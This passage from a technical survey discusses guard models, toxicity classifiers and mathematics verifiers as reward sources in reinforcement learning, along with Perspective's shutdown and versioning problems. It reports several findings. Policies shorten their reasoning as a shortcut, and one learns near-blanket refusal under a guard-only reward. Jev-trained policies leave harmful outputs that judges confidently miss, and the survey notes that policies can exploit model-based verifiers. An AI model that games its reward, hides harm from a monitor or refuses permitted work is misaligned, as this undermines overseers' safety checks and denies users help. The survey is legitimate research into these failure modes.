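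### Rewards for the right label

Reinforcement learning can also train the guard model itself. In *RSafe* (2025), the model writes out its reasoning and then labels a text as safe or unsafe. Training rewards only agreement with the dataset's label, and nothing checks the reasoning. RLVR in mathematics works the same way, except that here the stored label records someone's judgement. If an annotator mislabelled a text, training rewards the model for repeating the mistake and reinforces whatever reasons it gave.

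*Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) used GRPO to train models to recognise hateful and propagandistic memes and explain their decisions. The reasoning earned no reward, and during training the outputs rapidly became shorter while the reward kept rising. The paper interprets this as a shortcut, not as better reasoning. Shorter reasoning isn't necessarily worse, but the result fits Yu and colleagues' finding that a model's written reasoning can lose its influence on the answer when only the answer is rewarded.

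Training with GRPO from the start also hurt the labels. On one of the paper's datasets, it gave an accuracy of 70.9% but a macro-F1 of only 0.332. Macro-F1 gives every category equal weight, so a model that does badly on rare categories gets a low score. Training on examples of reasoning before GRPO raised accuracy only to 72.9% but macro-F1 to 0.577. Adding a reward for the reasoning brought macro-F1 to 0.597, with accuracy at 72.6%. The reward for correct labels evidently did little for the rare categories until the model had been trained on examples of how to reason about them.

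### Guard models as rewards

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an experiment that used the guard model to supply the reward for another model, Qwen3-4B. The prompts were harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and many were disguised to get past a model's safety training. Qwen3-4B first wrote eight responses to each prompt. The Qwen team then dropped every prompt whose responses were all safe or all unsafe, because Qwen3-4B would learn nothing from them. About 20,000 training examples remained.

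The simpler of two rewards was 1 if Qwen3Guard called both the reasoning and the response safe, and 0 otherwise. The other, called the hybrid reward, adds a score $w$ for helpfulness from a learned reward model:

$$r=\begin{cases}\min(-10,w) & \text{if unsafe,}\\ \min(-5,w) & \text{if a refusal,}\\ w & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A safe response with a helpfulness score of 3 keeps that score, while a refusal gets at most −5 and an unsafe response at most −10. The policy therefore receives more reward for refusing than for writing something harmful, and still more for a safe answer.

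The Qwen team measured safety with WildGuard, another guard model, and with Qwen3-235B, a large general-purpose model, to avoid grading with the classifier that gave the reward. These results are for the policy answering without reasoning first.

| Reward | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3Guard only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
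| Hybrid | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

With the simple reward, the policy learned to refuse almost everything, much as a toxicity score encourages bland text. This could happen without any error by Qwen3Guard, because a refusal is safe. The hybrid reward fixed the problem and slightly improved the policy's result on a test of general helpfulness, from 9.5 to 10.7.

WildGuard, the other guard model, classified 1.9% of the hybrid policy's responses as unsafe, while Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% as unsafe. The policy would have looked almost perfectly safe if the Qwen team had checked it only with WildGuard.

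Other developers prevent blanket refusals in similar ways. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) combines safety and helpfulness scores so that an unsafe answer gets no reward, even if it is helpful, and a safe but unhelpful answer gets little. The policy can still score well on a dangerous request by offering a safe alternative. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) adds harmless prompts to the training data and rewards the policy for completing them, with a separate safety reward for harmful prompts. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), Qwen3Guard supplies one reward for safe answers and another for answering sensitive questions instead of refusing them.

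### Harm that the judge confidently misses

Model-based verifiers in mathematics can accept nonsense from a policy that has learned to exploit them. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) investigated whether safety judges fail in a similar way. Jev is a commercial model that receives a prompt, a response and a yes/no question, and returns only a probability. The question here was whether the response meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property or society. Because Jev receives the prompt, it has context that Perspective lacked when the code sent it only a continuation. The reward is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of harm.

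Developers often trust such a judge when it is confident and send doubtful cases to a stronger model. Lee and colleagues set the threshold at 93%, so Jev's verdict stood if $p$ was below 0.07 or above 0.93. Before any training, they tested it on 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of them (11.2%), so those 30 would not reach the stronger model. It never confidently flagged a harmless response. Raising the threshold to 99% cut the share of confident misses to 1.9% but sent 63% of all responses to the stronger model.

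Llama-Guard-3, another guard model, confidently missed about as many harmful responses as Jev did, including 15 of the 30 that Jev confidently missed. If the two models' errors were independent, they would have shared about three misses.

Lee and colleagues then trained two policies, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO. They used mainly Qwen3Guard to track how much harmful text Jev confidently passed, with OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss-120b as a second judge. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 responses to harmful prompts are harmful early in training, and Jev passes four of them. Later, only four of 100 are harmful, and Jev passes two. The number of harmful responses Jev passes has halved, but the share it passes has risen from 20% to 50%.

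In all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, the amount of harmful text that Jev passed went down, although in four of them the change was too small to rule out chance. In most runs, however, this text made up a larger share of the remaining harmful output, because training reduced the harm that Jev missed more slowly than the harm it could recognise. The policies therefore became safer by the usual measures, but their remaining harmful outputs became harder to detect.

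When Lee and colleagues used a cruder reward, giving 1 for every response with $p$ below 0.5 and 0 for the rest, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed increased in both runs. A possible reason is that a response with $p=0.05$ then gets the same reward as one with $p=0.001$, so training no longer favours the more clearly safe one. The probability reward keeps a small difference between them. In mathematics, a reward of 1 or 0 loses no such information, because an answer is either correct or incorrect.

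Two people read 200 outputs from the end of training and found ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger judge in this setup, flagged none of them, and frontier models flagged at most one. Sending more cases to a better language model would therefore not have solved the problem of missed harmful responses.

Jev was still a useful reward. Training the Llama policy with Jev and a reward for helpfulness on ordinary prompts lowered the success rate of harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test, from 28.7% to at most 3.3%. HarmBench uses its own classifier, so Jev did not grade the result. But different judges often miss the same responses, so the 3.3% figure may also leave out some harmful responses.

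## What happens to training and its results when the tool changes or closes?

A policy keeps working after the tool used to reward it changes or closes, because its weights already store what it learned. But other researchers may no longer be able to repeat the training, extend it or compare it fairly with newer work. The toxicity classifier Perspective has changed without notice, and Jigsaw is about to shut it down. Most mathematics software is safer because developers can keep a copy of the version they used, but they can't keep a copy of the WolframAlpha web service.

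### The end of Perspective

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay active until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. It handled requests for access and higher quotas only until February 2026. It offers no direct help with moving to another service, though it mentions that Perspective has inspired other tools. Hartmann and colleagues collected scores from Perspective until 28 August.

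February was probably the practical deadline for training. A run like Quark's needs more than a million queries, and Lu and colleagues needed a higher quota. A team without a higher quota by February could still score a small test set, but could hardly train a policy.

### Why rescoring does not repair a reward

When a tool used only for measurement changes, researchers can rescore the old texts with the new version, and the new scores will be comparable with one another. A tool used as a reward source has also influenced which texts the policy writes, and rescoring can't undo that.

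Suppose a policy was trained on the old version of a toxicity classifier, and the published result is the toxicity that version measured. The policy's outputs can be rescored with the new version, but a fair test of the training method under the new version requires training the policy again with that version and then scoring its outputs.

In the earlier example, training on a biased score cut the share of outputs that mention a minority from 5% to about 0.26%. If the classifier's developers later remove the bias, moderators benefit at once, but the trained policy still mentions the minority at the lower rate. Further training on the corrected score does not reward a return to the old rate, because harmless outputs now earn the same reward with or without such a mention. Only a KL penalty would pull the policy back towards the original model. The reliable remedy is to restart training from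 the original model.

Deng and Raffel ran into this problem in *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) when they compared their method, RAD, with earlier ones. RAD does not change the language model's weights. As the model generates text, a small reward model scores the most likely next tokens, and RAD makes the less toxic ones more probable. Deng and Raffel trained the reward model on about 2 million comments with human labels and used Perspective only to grade the results.

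Because Perspective changes over time, they rescored the outputs of most earlier methods in May and June 2023. For PPO and Quark, they copied Lu and colleagues' published figures, reasoning that a different version of Perspective would have produced a different policy. The table compares the figures in *Quark* with the rescored ones.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity, published | Rescored in 2023 | Toxicity probability, published | Rescored in 2023 |
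|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.384 | 52.0% | 25.7% |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.270 | 36.0% | 9.3% |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.201 | 12.8% | 2.1% |
| PPO | 0.218 | – | 4.4% | – |
| Quark | 0.196 | – | 3.5% | – |

In the published figures, DExperts has a toxicity probability more than three times Quark's. When the rescored figure for DExperts is compared with the old one for Quark, DExperts appears safer, although neither model has changed. Rescoring lowered average maximum toxicity by 27% for GPT-2 and by 36% for DExperts, so no single conversion factor can correct the old scores.

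Deng and Raffel were right that rescoring could not show how Quark would perform if trained on the newer version, but the rescored figure would still have been more useful than the old one. If training works equally well, a policy trained on the new version should do at least as well on that version as a policy trained on the old one, so the rescored figure would be a rough upper limit on the toxicity of a retrained Quark.

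Abadal Lloret and colleagues later supplied such a figure by retesting Quark's model, which scored an average maximum toxicity of 0.148 instead of 0.196. This affects the conclusion that RAD matches methods that retrain the model. At a perplexity close to Quark's, RAD scored between 0.18 and 0.21, which is level with Quark's old figure but worse than its newer one. With stronger steering, RAD reached 0.099, but its text was less fluent. The comparison is still approximate, since Perspective may have changed again between the two tests.

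### How far the scores moved

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of such changes in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In February 2023 they rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored before September 2020. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues call this a 49% drop, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat the figure, but the counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

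The scores of the full sentences also changed. Gehman and colleagues had selected 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale. After rescoring, the lowest quarter contained 48,600 and the highest only 5,228.

Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The toxicity score for the opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores for several prompts with compound or misspelled obscenities rose from below 0.25 to above 0.6. A policy trained on the older version of the classifier would have lost reward for writing about arthropods and could have earned nearly full reward for some obscenities.

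Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored outputs from 37 models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that had been public for only about six months. HELM adds new models over time, and it had kept the scores each model received when it was added. After rescoring, the share of toxic outputs on toxic prompts changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

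The number of rank changes overstates the disruption, because many models had nearly equal scores. For example, text-davinci-002 dropped three places although its share stayed at 10.1%. The least toxic models hardly changed rank, so someone using HELM to pick one of them would have made much the same choice, but someone comparing two models in the middle of the list could have reached the opposite conclusion.

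Old scores can also affect an experiment through the choice of prompts. Researchers often score a model's new outputs but keep the 2020 labels that divide the prompts into toxic and non-toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts too, the models' measured toxicity rose, especially on toxic prompts. This makes sense because the old toxic group included thousands of prompts like the one about arthropods, which rarely lead to abusive outputs. The RL-IF experiment used stored scores to choose its training prompts, selecting those with a toxicity score above 0.3. The current version of Perspective would have selected a different set.

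### When the score changes during training

Perspective could also change halfway through a training run. Jigsaw announces updates on a mailing list, but Pozzobon and colleagues report that it can't notify users of every one. Users can't request an older version, and they can't record which version they used because the service returns no version number.

The effect of a tool change depends on the training algorithm. Suppose an update lowers every toxicity score by 0.1. GRPO compares outputs for the same prompt that the classifier scored at about the same time, so the shift cancels out. Under PPO, every output's reward is 0.1 higher than the value function predicts, so training briefly reinforces all outputs until the value function adjusts. Quark is more vulnerable because it keeps old continuations in its pool with their original rewards. Newer continuations would move into the best quantile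 just because the newer version had scored them. The changes that Pozzobon and colleagues found raised some texts' scores and lowered others, and none of these algorithms can cancel such changes.

Pozzobon and colleagues suggest that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, they should rescore all the earlier models. A developer could do the same in training by sending the same few hundred texts to the classifier before each round and pausing the run if their scores shift. This would detect an update, but the developer still couldn't get the old version back.

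### What an archive can save

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend always rescoring the released outputs when making comparisons with published work. This will be impossible with Perspective after December, so Hartmann and colleagues have built an archive of its scores for 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts and nearly 2 million comments from Civil Comments. They obtained scores for 5.9 million of about 6.2 million texts, and most of the failures were in languages that Perspective does not support. Each record gives six scores and the time of the query, which is the nearest available substitute for a version number. It contains an identifier instead of the text, so users have to get the text from the original dataset, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

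This archive gives researchers a reference point for existing texts, all scored within about three months. They can use it to measure how closely another classifier agrees with Perspective, but it can't provide a reward for a sentence a policy has just written.

A developer could train a new classifier to imitate Perspective's archived scores and use its scores as the reward. The new classifier would probably copy many of Perspective's errors and add some of its own. Even if it closely matched Perspective on the archived texts, it might not do so on a policy's outputs. Hartmann and colleagues advise using the archive only for historical comparison and relying on human labels for new evaluations where possible.

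They also ask Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language and the guidelines it gave annotators. With the weights, researchers could run one version of Perspective on their own machines indefinitely, to score new texts and train new policies. Jigsaw's closing notice does not include such a release.

### Choosing a successor

A replacement for Perspective should let developers keep the exact version they used, and its makers should state what the score means. Hartmann and colleagues list these among ten requirements for a successor and conclude that no available classifier meets both. The table applies their assessment to four alternatives: Detoxify, OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma.

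| Classifier | Can a developer keep one version? | Who defines harmful text? |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Yes, it is open | Jigsaw, through the labelled comments from its three public competitions |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | No, the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest" may change | OpenAI, with 13 fixed categories |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Yes, but the instructions need saving too | Whoever writes the instructions |

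Detoxify avoids silent updates but keeps Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it rates profanity as toxic regardless of tone or intent. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18.

Using OpenAI's service would create almost the same dependence as using Perspective. OpenAI runs the free service and can replace the model without changing its name. A developer who trains on its scores could face the same problems that Deng and Raffel had with Quark.

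Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written definition of harmful content as input along with each text. Hartmann and colleagues object that this leaves the definition to the user, and that people track versions of these instructions no more carefully than they tracked versions of models. A developer can meet the second objection by storing the instructions with the weights and publishing both, so that another team could use exactly the same reward. Readers could also see the definition, though it might not be a good one.

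A fixed classifier is never updated to recognize new slurs or coded language, and its mistakes stay in place. For example, a developer who had frozen the 2020 version of Perspective would still be penalizing sentences about arthropods. It is therefore sensible to keep the same version within a training run and across runs that will be compared, and to update between projects. The new policy can then also be scored with the older classifier to show how much of a difference in scores comes from the update.

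Good versioning alone would not have prevented the shutdown. Hartmann and colleagues contrast Perspective with Dynabench, a testing platform that Meta started and handed over in 2022 to MLCommons, a non-profit. They want academic societies to set up a permanent body that could take over such tools. They acknowledge that nobody has found a lasting way to pay for such a body, since research grants usually end long before the need for maintenance does.

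### Versions of mathematics software

Mathematics checkers change as well. Chen and colleagues specify that their verifier used SymPy 1.12 and ANTLR runtime 4.11.1, a library SymPy needs to read LaTeX. They call this combination crucial for judging symbolic equivalence accurately. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) also cites a specific version of Math-Verify, 0.6.1.

A mismatch between such components could harm training without stopping the run. If the LaTeX parser fails and the verifier falls back on comparing strings, it will reject correct answers in unfamiliar notation, and the developer will see only a somewhat lower reward. Recording the version number is not enough to rule this out, because Xin found that two settings of the same Math-Verify package disagreed on about half of her test pairs. A useful record therefore also includes the settings, the time limit and the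 code that extracts the answer. The version can also affect the training data if developers use the verifier to choose which problems to keep, as Chen and colleagues did with a rule-based verifier.

An update to SymPy does less harm than an update to a toxicity classifier. SymPy is free to copy, so anyone can install the old version years later and no company can withdraw it. When two versions disagree about an answer, a mathematician can usually work out which is right, but when two toxicity scores differ, there may be no correct score. Both versions of a mathematics checker also reward mostly correct answers, so what a policy learned from one should remain useful under the other.

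### WolframAlpha's terms

Nobody outside Wolfram can freeze the WolframAlpha web service at a particular version. According to WolframAlpha's terms of use, Wolfram continually works on new algorithms for computation and language analysis, and updates its data automatically or by hand. The value of an integral will not change, but the service might interpret an ambiguous question differently, and its answer to a question about a country's population will change.

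WolframAlpha's free allowance is far too small for training. It covers up to 2,000 calls a month, for non-commercial use only. Chen and colleagues began with 1,024 answers per training step, so the allowance would cover one step a month. In later phases they sampled 16 outputs per problem instead of eight, and a single step would exceed the allowance.

Larger users of Wolfram's API need a contract. Under the commercial terms, Wolfram charges by the number of queries and asks customers to warn it of unplanned exceptional use. It can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, whereas Jigsaw's users had at least ten months' notice.

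The commercial terms also forbid applications to cache WolframAlpha's results, which could be a problem for a developer who wants to collect reference answers from it before training. Collecting answers to 49,000 problems would take just over two years on the free allowance. It could be quick with a paid licence, but a stored set of reference answers looks very much like a cache, so the developer would be wise to get Wolfram's written permission first.

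Permission to call the service may not include permission to train on its results. Wolfram's list of questions about WolframAlpha's APIs lists language model training separately from commercial use. Wolfram's *LEGAL INFORMATION* prohibits customers from using some of the company's other services, including Wolfram Cloud, to "create, train or improve" a substantially similar product. Those terms don't govern the WolframAlpha API, but they could matter to a developer who sends code to Wolfram's service for language models, which uses Wolfram Cloud technology. It is debatable whether a general-purpose language model is "substantially similar" to a computation service, but a model trained specifically to solve integrals would be harder to defend.

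Wolfram sells alternatives that suit training better. It offers large customers versions of WolframAlpha that run on their premises, which would remove the network delay and might let them control updates. It may also supply snapshots of the Wolfram Knowledgebase for offline use, and it offers a separate collection of verified functions and identities specifically for training language models. A developer could keep a Knowledgebase snapshot for as long as the licence allows and draw reference answers from it without querying Wolfram during training.
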